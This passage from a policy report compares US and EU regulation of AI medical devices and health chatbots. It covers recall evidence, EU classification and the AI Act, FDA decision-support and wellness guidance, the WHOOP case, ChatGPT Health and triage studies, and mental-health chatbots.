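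### Whether untested devices fail more often

Recalls roughly indicate whether the missing studies matter. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, 43% of them within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

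*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued, of which 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, 7.2% for devices whose documents did not make clear whether there was one, and 2.6% for devices with one. These raw figures point in the same direction as Lee's.

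The difference became much less certain when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. Devices with missing study information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high as that of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. The paper still reports an increased likelihood of recall because its threshold for a finding was an 80% probability that the effect was real.

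Hardware had a clearer effect. Makers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale, and companies can fix software with an update they do not label a recall. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing catches some faults before sale, but they do not establish how many.

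### Rule 11 and its four classes

The EU has no dedicated public list of AI devices on its market, as Windecker and colleagues point out, so comparable counts are hard to produce. On paper, EU law is stricter about software. Rule 11, one of the MDR's 22 classification rules, covers software that monitors the body or informs diagnosis or treatment. The table is based on the summary by Marsfeldt and colleagues and includes their examples.

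| Class | What the software does | Example | Evidence | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Has a medical purpose that no higher class covers | Fertility calculator based on validated algorithms | Technical documentation; published literature may be enough | The maker certifies its own product |
| IIa | Informs diagnosis or treatment, or monitors physiological processes | Program that lists recommended cancer treatments from a patient's history | Technical documentation, quality management system and clinical evidence | Notified body, with a limited review of documents |
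| IIb | Informs decisions where an error could cause serious deterioration or surgery, or monitors vital signs where an error could mean immediate danger | App that detects an abnormal heartbeat and contacts clinicians | The same three items as IIa | Notified body, with an expanded review and audits |
| III | Informs decisions where an error could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke | The same three items as IIa | Notified body, with a comprehensive review and full audits |

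Requirements increase most from Class I to Class IIa, because the list of required items stays the same in the higher classes. Rule 11 does not prescribe a study design for any class, so the maker has to persuade the notified body that its clinical evidence is strong enough for the device's risk.

UpDoc would probably be in Class IIb or III if its maker sold it in the EU, because a wrong insulin dose can cause serious harm or death. The company would then need clinical evidence for a product that the FDA cleared without any, and the 2023 trial might be an important part of the file.

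Stricter review may also reduce the number of products. Sivakumar and colleagues note that approvals of AI radiology devices have declined in the EU as its rules have evolved, while peer-reviewed studies of clinical outcomes have become more common. Both trends are consistent with the rules forcing companies to collect better evidence or stay out of the market, but the timing alone does not prove that the rules caused them.

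### What the AI Act adds to a medical device

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third-party assessment. Devices of Class IIa or above require this assessment. A stroke chatbot sold as software always meets the first condition because it is itself the device, but in Class I it does not require the assessment.

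The AI Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. The provider must manage these risks, use training and test data of adequate quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. A provider that builds on another company's model also needs a written agreement with that supplier, covering the information and technical access required to comply. The notified body checks these requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the provider does not need a separate review.

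The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028 mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems outside regulated products, such as software that screens job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027.

A device lawfully on the market before the requirements take effect can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a stroke chatbot in July 2028 could therefore avoid requirements that would apply to an identical chatbot launched that September. The exemption would end with the first significant design change, which may come quickly for a product based on a language model.

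The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for user assistance, convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that only speeds up a hospital scanner could therefore leave the high-risk category. The change makes little difference to a stand-alone chatbot, which is a product in its own right.

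The change with the most uncertain effect lets the European Commission limit duplicate duties. The Commission may reduce specific AI Act requirements where another product law, such as the MDR, already provides equal or better protection, provided overall protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Until it does, a chatbot maker cannot know how much work the AI Act will add to its MDR file. Legislators went further for machinery, moving it almost entirely out of the Act's direct reach. Separate attempts are being made to do the same for medical devices and to rewrite Rule 11.

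### What the stroke chatbot would have to show

A hospital might give stroke patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medication and sends their recovery questionnaires to their doctors. In the United States, the chatbot's maker would have difficulty using UpDoc as a predicate, because advice after a stroke is a different intended use from insulin dosing. Unless the maker found a closer match, it would probably need to file a De Novo request, which the FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. If the FDA considered the risk too high for De Novo, the maker would need premarket approval instead.

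In the EU, the chatbot would be at least Class IIa. A notified body could argue for IIb or III, since a wrong answer about blood thinners might lead to a serious bleed or another stroke. The five questions about evidence would then have roughly these answers.

| Question | United States, by De Novo | European Union, Class IIa or above |
|---|---|---|
| What must the maker show? | Benefits that probably outweigh the risks, and controls that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Safety and clinical effectiveness; from August 2028 also the AI Act's requirements, such as data quality and human oversight |
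| By what kind of study? | Software and other laboratory tests, plus clinical data if applicable | Clinical evidence strong enough for the class, with no study design fixed by Rule 11 |
| To whom? | The FDA | A notified body |
| Before or after sale? | Review before sale, then reports of adverse events | Review before sale, then monitoring and public notices about safety corrections |
| What triggers renewal? | A major change in intended use, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised change plan covers it | A substantial change; from August 2028 a significant redesign also ends an older chatbot's exemption from the AI Act |

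The kind of study required is the least settled of these answers, and the maker can influence it through design choices. It could copy UpDoc's design, in which the language model only collects information and explains a plan, while fixed rules set by a clinician determine the advice. The FDA might then accept software and usability tests as most of the evidence, as it did for insulin. The maker would still have to show that the model correctly records what patients tell it and explains the plan accurately.

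If the language model composes the medical advice itself, there is no fixed formula to verify. The maker would need clinicians to grade its answers to a large, realistic set of patients' questions, including some from people whose stroke has affected their speech or writing, and would also need to find out what patients do with the answers. The most convincing evidence would be a prospective trial that compared the model with ordinary discharge care and counted medication errors, delays in seeking help for a new stroke, and hospital readmissions. Neither the De Novo rules nor Rule 11 expressly requires such a trial, so the FDA or the notified body would have to decide whether anything less was enough.

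## Wellness products and decision support excluded from device review

A company that sells health software in the United States can avoid the device pathway, and the evidence it requires, in two ways. Congress has excluded some software from the legal definition of a device, including certain tools for clinicians and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements for some products that it could regulate, a practice called enforcement discretion. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to both. Many programs that predict a patient's risk of disease, and wristbands that estimate blood pressure, can now be sold without its review.

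### The four conditions for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that informs a clinician's decisions, for example by warning that two drugs interact. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some of it out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists four conditions, all of which a software function has to meet:

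1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
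4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

The exclusion applies to functions, so one product can contain a function that is a device and another that is not.

The conditions about data depend on how continuously something is measured. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, which software can analyse and still be excluded from device review. Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

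The stroke chatbot cannot use this exclusion because it advises patients, not professionals. Its maker could build a version for doctors. In one of the FDA's examples, software takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments. That software satisfies the condition about recommendations, and it is not a device if it also meets the other three conditions.

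The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions allows independent review, because such review takes time. People tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, and the agency thinks this "automation bias" increases when they have to act quickly. Software that analyses patients' information for signs of a stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. So is an algorithm that advises whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre, even though it works from a radiologist's reported findings rather than the scan itself.

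### Legal exclusion and enforcement discretion

The FDA cannot regulate excluded software as a device, and the government can restore that authority only in limited circumstances. The decision support exclusion does not cover software that meets the criteria for Class III. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also end this exclusion for a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only by formal order after a comment period.

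Enforcement discretion protects a company less than exclusion does. The product may still legally be a device, but the FDA has said in guidance that it does not intend to enforce the requirements. That guidance does not bind the agency, which can replace it. At launch, the FDA requires no evidence for either kind of product. If it later changes its policy, however, the maker of a product under enforcement discretion could need a clinical file that it never prepared.

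### What changed for decision support

Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software was a device if it gave the clinician one specific output instead of a list of options or complete information. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* and found that the FDA removed this language on 6 January 2026. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the condition about recommendations, but it will not enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

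The FDA also deleted a statement that software fails this condition if it calculates a risk score for a disease or reports that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, confirms that software with a single risk score now falls under enforcement discretion where that is clinically appropriate. The policy's wording suits treatment recommendations better than risk scores. A guideline may well recommend only one antibiotic for a patient, but a risk score is a prediction, and it is not obvious what the other "options" would be.

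Other changes were smaller. The 2022 guidance limited "medical information about a patient" to the type clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Under the new version, less commonly discussed information can qualify if well-accepted sources support its relevance. Developers can also describe their algorithms in more general terms, which Gonzalez and Newberger welcome because the earlier disclosure requirements seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets.

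The FDA illustrates its policy with nearly identical products that it treats differently. In the table, "discretion" means the software is a device but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules, and "excluded" means it is not a device.

| No FDA review | FDA review | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test (discretion) | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | The clinician has too little time to review the basis |
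| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics (discretion) | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | It analyses a signal |
| Drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings (discretion) | Analyses the image to produce the findings | It analyses a medical image |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain (discretion) | Chooses one for acute back pain after an injury | The patient may need immediate treatment |
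| Ranks cancer drugs and gives the clinician full reports of the studies behind the ranking (excluded) | Ranks depression treatments without the full reports | The clinician cannot check the basis |

Developers should find the rules on images and signals fairly easy to apply because they know what data their software uses, but urgency is harder to judge. An FDA official said at the town hall that the 24-hour prediction fails because clinicians would not have time to consider its basis, but that some other predictions of harm within 24 hours might pass. The FDA's examples include a tool that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, which falls under enforcement discretion, and one that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements, which does not. A company whose software predicts a second stroke within 30 days of discharge could find support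 for either treatment of its product.

None of the differences in the table concerns the software's accuracy. A poor long-term risk score can avoid the review that an excellent 24-hour score must undergo. The FDA relies on clinicians to notice wrong advice, so it reviews the software whose errors they are least able to catch.

### The policy for low-risk wellness products

The Cures Act also excludes software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. The law firm Covington explains in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that wellness products other than software depend on enforcement discretion instead.

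The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers products that are for general wellness only and present a low risk to safety. The agency's device centre does not intend to examine whether such a product is a device, or whether it complies with device law if it is one. A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls.

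The maker of a wellness product may mention a disease only in limited ways. For example, the maker of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise can claim that this tracking, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The policy no longer covers the app if the maker claims that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

The 2026 version replaced one from 2019. It keeps the two tests but, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), now expressly covers wearables that monitor the body. A non-invasive product may estimate blood pressure, blood glucose, oxygen saturation or heart rate variability if the results are solely for wellness. It must not replace an authorised device or guide medical treatment, and any values that look like those clinicians use must have been validated.

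A wristband that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor to help users follow their activity and recovery can be a wellness product, but it falls outside the wellness policy if any claim implies medical use. A wearable that estimates blood glucose to show how food affects the user also falls outside the policy if it uses microneedles, because they pierce the skin.

The policy is least clear about what a wearable may tell its user. The product may show clinical values if they are validated, but not diagnostic thresholds. When a reading falls outside the range "appropriate for general wellness use", the product may suggest that evaluation by a health professional could help, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger object that nobody knows how to set a wellness range that differs from a clinical one, and that users will be confused if a device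 suggests they see a doctor without telling them why.

### WHOOP and blood pressure estimates

The change for wearables followed a dispute with WHOOP, which makes fitness bands. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates users' blood pressure each morning. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, users calibrate it once with an ordinary cuff, and it then uses their heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and compared its results with clinical readings. The company did not seek FDA authorisation for the feature, although it had obtained clearance for another that records the heart's electrical activity.

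After two meetings with WHOOP, the FDA sent the company a warning letter on 14 July 2025. The *Warning Letter* (2025) argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a device whatever WHOOP called it. The agency also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, which showed users a target range, and WHOOP's website, which advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights". WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence for the FDA, which had also found people using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

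In the letter, the FDA also warned that falsely low readings could reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then go without treatment. A doctor who later measured a high value might attribute it to nerves. The FDA listed stroke, heart attack and heart failure as possible results. It did not present evidence that WHOOP's estimates were inaccurate, and the company later stressed that the agency had not questioned their accuracy.

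In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, WHOOP argued that the feature is the kind of lifestyle software that Congress excluded in the Cures Act, because it helps people understand how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise. The company also required every member to acknowledge that the feature is not a medical device. In August it said that it would not disable the feature (Bloomberg Government, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025).

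Both WHOOP's and the FDA's arguments had weaknesses. The statute excludes only software that is "unrelated" to diagnosis, and doctors diagnose hypertension from blood pressure readings. WHOOP also conceded in its own article that the effects of blood pressure on sleep and performance "are not well understood or widely studied", which makes the wellness purpose harder to defend. But the FDA's reasoning could apply to almost any bodily measurement, since doctors use most of them to diagnose something. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the agency's position was weak and that it had invented the idea of an inherent association. The agency did have some precedent, because it had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention hypertension.

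The January guidance largely resolved the dispute. It includes the example of a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure, sleep and pulse rate, which the FDA accepts as low-risk if the values are validated. WHOOP changed its feature and labelling, and the agency closed the case on 17 June 2026. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) gives no details of the changes, but *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they met the requirements for wellness devices.

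WHOOP can therefore sell the feature, but the FDA did not agree that Congress had excluded it from device regulation. The agency used its enforcement discretion, writing that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter does not cover WHOOP's other products or later changes to the feature, so WHOOP has no assurance that the FDA will treat a new version the same way.

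### The evidence that remains and who checks it

A developer whose decision support meets the four conditions does not have to send the FDA any evidence, but still needs some because clinicians cannot review a recommendation without knowing where it came from. The FDA recommends that developers identify the data the software needs, explain how they built and validated the algorithm, and describe the results of any clinical validation studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients. The software should also show them when information about an individual patient is missing or unexpected.

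These are recommendations, and a developer may enable independent review in another way. The developer also decides for itself whether it has succeeded. It can ask the FDA for a formal answer through a 513(g) request or for feedback through a Q-Submission, but neither is required. The FDA may request information about usability testing if it doubts that a product qualifies. At the town hall, an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what that testing should consist of.

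In practice, the clinician who uses the software checks its output, and nobody has to show that clinicians do this well. The statute requires only that the developer intend to enable the review. A more demanding test would give clinicians both right and wrong recommendations under normal working conditions and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

Language models make independent review harder. The FDA says that software with a language model may qualify for the exclusion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. A model can easily produce an explanation with its advice, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because clinicians cannot see which variables influenced its recommendations. The doctors' version of the stroke chatbot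 might have the same problem, which its maker could reduce by having the software quote the guideline and the patient data behind each suggestion.

Makers of wellness products need less evidence. A wearable that displays values like those clinicians use needs validation, but the manufacturer's own testing can be enough, and the FDA does not ask to see it. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy or number of participants. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* that it is still an open question how much validation is enough. The FDA warns that a product is not shown to be safe or effective just because the policy covers it.

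The policy also relieves makers of duties after sale, such as reporting injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, so the agency may learn little about how often wellness wearables give misleading readings. Some of these products could instead come under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose authority generally covers consumer products unless they are legally devices.

### The case for the change and the case against it

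Commissioner Marty Makary said in a video that the new documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The law firm Haynes Boone reports in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the FDA also considered some updates necessary to "adapt to the times". The change fitted the government's wider policy. Weeks before the WHOOP letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy had told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

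Critics of the 2022 decision-support guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, also argued that it imposed limits without a clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The firm had earlier warned in *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that developers might add weaker options to a screen just to avoid giving a single recommendation. It recalled that negotiators of the Cures Act had focused on limiting the exclusion to software for professionals, not on how many options the software shows.

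This objection to the old rule is convincing because the number of options is a poor measure of risk. Five bad suggestions can do more harm than one good one. The FDA had the rule because it thought clinicians might accept a single answer too readily. The new policy relies on independent review to guard against this, which the agency seldom checks.

For wearables, the best argument for the change is consistency. Large companies had sold heart-rate monitors with alerts for years on an uncertain legal basis. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, smaller companies that asked the FDA about similar products learned that theirs were devices. Under a written policy, the same rules apply to both groups, and companies that ask are no longer at a disadvantage.

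Critics of the change are mainly concerned about safety. Gonzalez and Newberger, who consider the FDA's past approach to low-risk software too conservative, still question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patients, and they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. For wearables, the critics' strongest evidence is the FDA's own warning letter of July 2025, in which the agency wrote that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function", partly because it actively regulates other blood pressure monitors. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA still tells companies to consider whether it regulates products of the same type, yet it accepts a blood pressure wristband as low-risk without explaining what has changed. The validation requirement addresses part of the concern about false readings, but only if manufacturers test their products well without outside review.

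The FDA issued both documents without first seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. Anyone can still send comments, but the agency might not act on them until it next revises the guidance. If the FDA had asked earlier, commenters could have pointed out the confusion over wellness ranges, or asked how soon a predicted event must be before a decision counts as urgent. The Cures Act requires the government to allow time for comment before it brings excluded decision support back under device law, but the FDA did not have to do this before it stopped enforcing that law against risk scores and blood pressure wristbands.

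## Health chatbots sold as consumer software

A company that offers the public a health chatbot with no medical purpose can launch it in the United States or the EU without first showing a regulator that it is safe. Other laws still cover the company's advertising, what it tells users and what it owes people the chatbot harms. Authorities mostly ask for evidence under these laws once the product is on sale, and often only after an injury.

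### US advertising, liability and state law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, which requires a company to have evidence for a health claim before making it. The FTC's 2022 guidance on health products generally expects randomised controlled trials in people, so a company that advertises its chatbot as a way to reduce anxiety faces a demanding standard. But the company can keep its evidence private unless the FTC investigates. The standard also depends on the claim, so a company that promises only "answers to your health questions" needs little evidence in advance, even if some of the answers could injure someone.

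People injured by a chatbot can sue under state law, usually for negligence or for selling a defective product. They generally have to prove that the advice caused the injury, and US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as a product. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its internal test results, but only after the harm has happened.

Liability may be heavier for consumer software than for some authorised devices, because the maker of a wellness chatbot has no authorisation to cite in its defence. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety, although a 510(k) clearance generally does not. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned at an FDA meeting in November 2025 that companies might use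 an authorisation to shield themselves when people they had harmed sought redress.

State legislatures have added more specific duties. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile count more than 200 statutes in 48 states, most of them narrow laws about transparency, consumer protection or child safety. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 the operators must also report to the state every year. Another California law bars AI products from using titles that imply a health care licence.

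Utah comes closest to requiring a test before launch. Its 2025 law on mental-health chatbots gives a company a legal defence if, among other things, it tests the chatbot before release to ensure that it is no riskier than therapy with a licensed therapist. A company can skip the test if it gives up the defence. The future of many state AI laws is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump authorised the Justice Department to challenge those his administration considers too onerous.

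### EU transparency, product safety and liability

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's transparency duty has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious to the user. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, comes closer to requiring a safety assessment. The manufacturer of a consumer product must analyse its risks, keep technical documentation up to date and report serious accidents, but no outside body reviews the analysis before sale. The regulation's definition of a product does not mention software, so it is less certain to cover a stand-alone app than a talking toy.

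The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or causal link that seems likely. It can also order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. These rules do not require studies, but a company with no test results would find it hard to defend itself.

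### ChatGPT Health and its intended purpose

The most widely used product in this category is probably ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. ChatGPT uses the data to explain test results, help users prepare for appointments or advise on diet and exercise. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the product as support for medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI first offered access to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

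OpenAI did a lot of testing that no device regulator had required. More than 260 physicians gave feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times, and the company scores its models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided which results were good enough.

In July the company opened the feature to users across the United States. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. OpenAI had first built a separate space for health conversations, but over 70% of early users kept discussing health in the main chat. OpenAI now lets users draw on their medical data in any conversation, which makes it harder to treat the general assistant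 and the health product as separate products with different purposes.

Martin and Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is legally a device under the FDA's broad reading of intended use. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, but Martin and Peile believe it has not built guardrails to stop people from using the product for diagnosis. They treat the lack of guardrails as a design choice that shows a medical purpose, and conclude that the FDA should be obliged to act.

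This argument would apply equally to an ordinary search engine, which also lacks such guardrails. OpenAI's own account of the product is better evidence. Congress excluded software that stores or displays laboratory results from the definition of a device, but not software that interprets them, and ChatGPT Health explains an individual's results. OpenAI also writes that physicians shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". In July its vice president for health products, Ashley Alexander, told reporters that the latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time. Advertising that ability is hard to reconcile with any claim that the product is not meant to assess illness.

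OpenAI's case for keeping ChatGPT Health outside medical device law rests on the product's stated purpose and on access. Alexander argued that hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online, that many cannot get timely care, and that clearer answers help them. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, a Reason article about mental-health chatbots published before the launch, makes a similar argument. It says that a product that doesn't claim to diagnose or treat a specific condition is a wellness tool, and that device rules would make such tools more expensive and scarcer. The argument from purpose is weaker for ChatGPT Health than for a meditation app because users give ChatGPT Health their medical records, while the argument from access doesn't depend on how the law classifies the product.

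In July, a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice the year before had delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He and the nonprofit helping to represent him want damages and have asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. If they succeed, a private lawsuit will have imposed a requirement similar to premarket review months after the product's release.

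### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health on 23 February 2026, about seven weeks after its launch. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports how the product responded to 60 patient scenarios written by clinicians, each presented in 16 variations. The product made most of its errors at the extremes of urgency, where it misjudged 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of the clearest emergencies. For example, it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

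ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). But in scenarios that played down the symptoms, its advice shifted markedly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). A stroke survivor whose family dismisses a numb arm as tiredness may resemble those scenarios more than the textbook case.

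Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 52% figure to just four scenarios, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. Across each scenario's 16 variations, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses, but it did so in only one of the four basic versions. The original test also made the product choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot.

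Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 basic scenarios to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work. In the original format, the six models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of responses, close to the 80.0% for ChatGPT Health in the released data. Their results on the four emergency scenarios changed with the format:

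| Format | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original structured text, answer by letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer by letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer in free text | 50% |

In every free-text answer that counted as a failure, the model still recommended same-day care. An earlier experiment with a different asthma scenario had the opposite result. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers given as a letter and in all 25 free-text answers.

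Nobody has a dependable failure rate for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI's 99% figure comes from its own evaluations and the independent figure rests on very few emergencies. A device maker would have had to resolve some of this uncertainty with a regulator before launch, but outside researchers began that work once ChatGPT Health was on sale.

These experiments also left out the patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) is a randomised study that included real users. Its 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source, such as a search engine. People with a chatbot chose the right course of action in under 44% of cases, no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The models were already old when the study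 appeared, and current ones may help more. But the design also tests for problems that better models do not automatically solve, such as users leaving out an important symptom or misreading good advice.

### Mental-health chatbots and the FDA's committee

The FDA has examined generative AI most closely in mental health. Its briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) cites estimates of tens of thousands of mental-health apps, most of them wellness products that the agency has not reviewed. By then the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI. It also does not enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products, such as an app that gives patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious.

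The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for diagnosing or treating mental illness. Its chair excluded broadly available AI tools from the discussion, although several speakers noted that people already use them for emotional support. The FDA described a hypothetical chatbot that treats major depression, then asked how the committee's advice would change as the use became riskier.

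| Proposed use | Evidence and safeguards the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with major depression who are not in therapy | Trials with a better comparison than a waiting list, measures of daily functioning, the rate at which the chatbot misses danger, and clinician oversight at first |
| Without prescription, for people who already have a diagnosis | Mild cases only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use, a check of the diagnosis and long-term safety data |
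| Without prescription, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proof that it can rule out other illnesses, and extensive randomised trials |
| The same for several conditions | A very high bar, including validated assessment tools and long-term research |
| On prescription, for patients aged 21 or under | Large paediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight |

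The committee only advises the FDA, which has taken few public steps since. Adam Moen, who tracks the subject for the app maker Veisund, found that by 29 September 2026 the FDA had issued no guidance on digital mental health and the committee had not met again. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026) also counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, none of them a generative product for a mental-health condition. The agency has a document on clinical evidence for such treatments on its agenda but has not set a date. Its August discussion paper on generative AI covers monitoring more generally. The FDA has also opened a pilot for digital devices that patients use under a clinician's supervision, which covers depression and anxiety among other conditions.

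Companies can sell emotional support without any of the trials the committee described. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash, told the committee that such wellness products are low-risk under current policy and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. These reminders do not solve this problem, because a user in crisis may ignore them and keep typing. Tom Maddox, a committee member, doubted that reminders alone can overcome people's trust in automated advice.

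There is some evidence that these chatbots help. The Reason article cites a randomised trial in which Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth researchers, reduced depressive symptoms by 51%. But the control group was on a waiting list, the kind of comparison the committee considered too weak. Staff also monitored every message for safety in near real time, so the trial cannot show how safe Therabot would be without that monitoring. The article also reports that 72% of Ash users in a ten-week study felt less lonely. It mentions no comparison group, and people who seek help when they feel worst often improve anyway.

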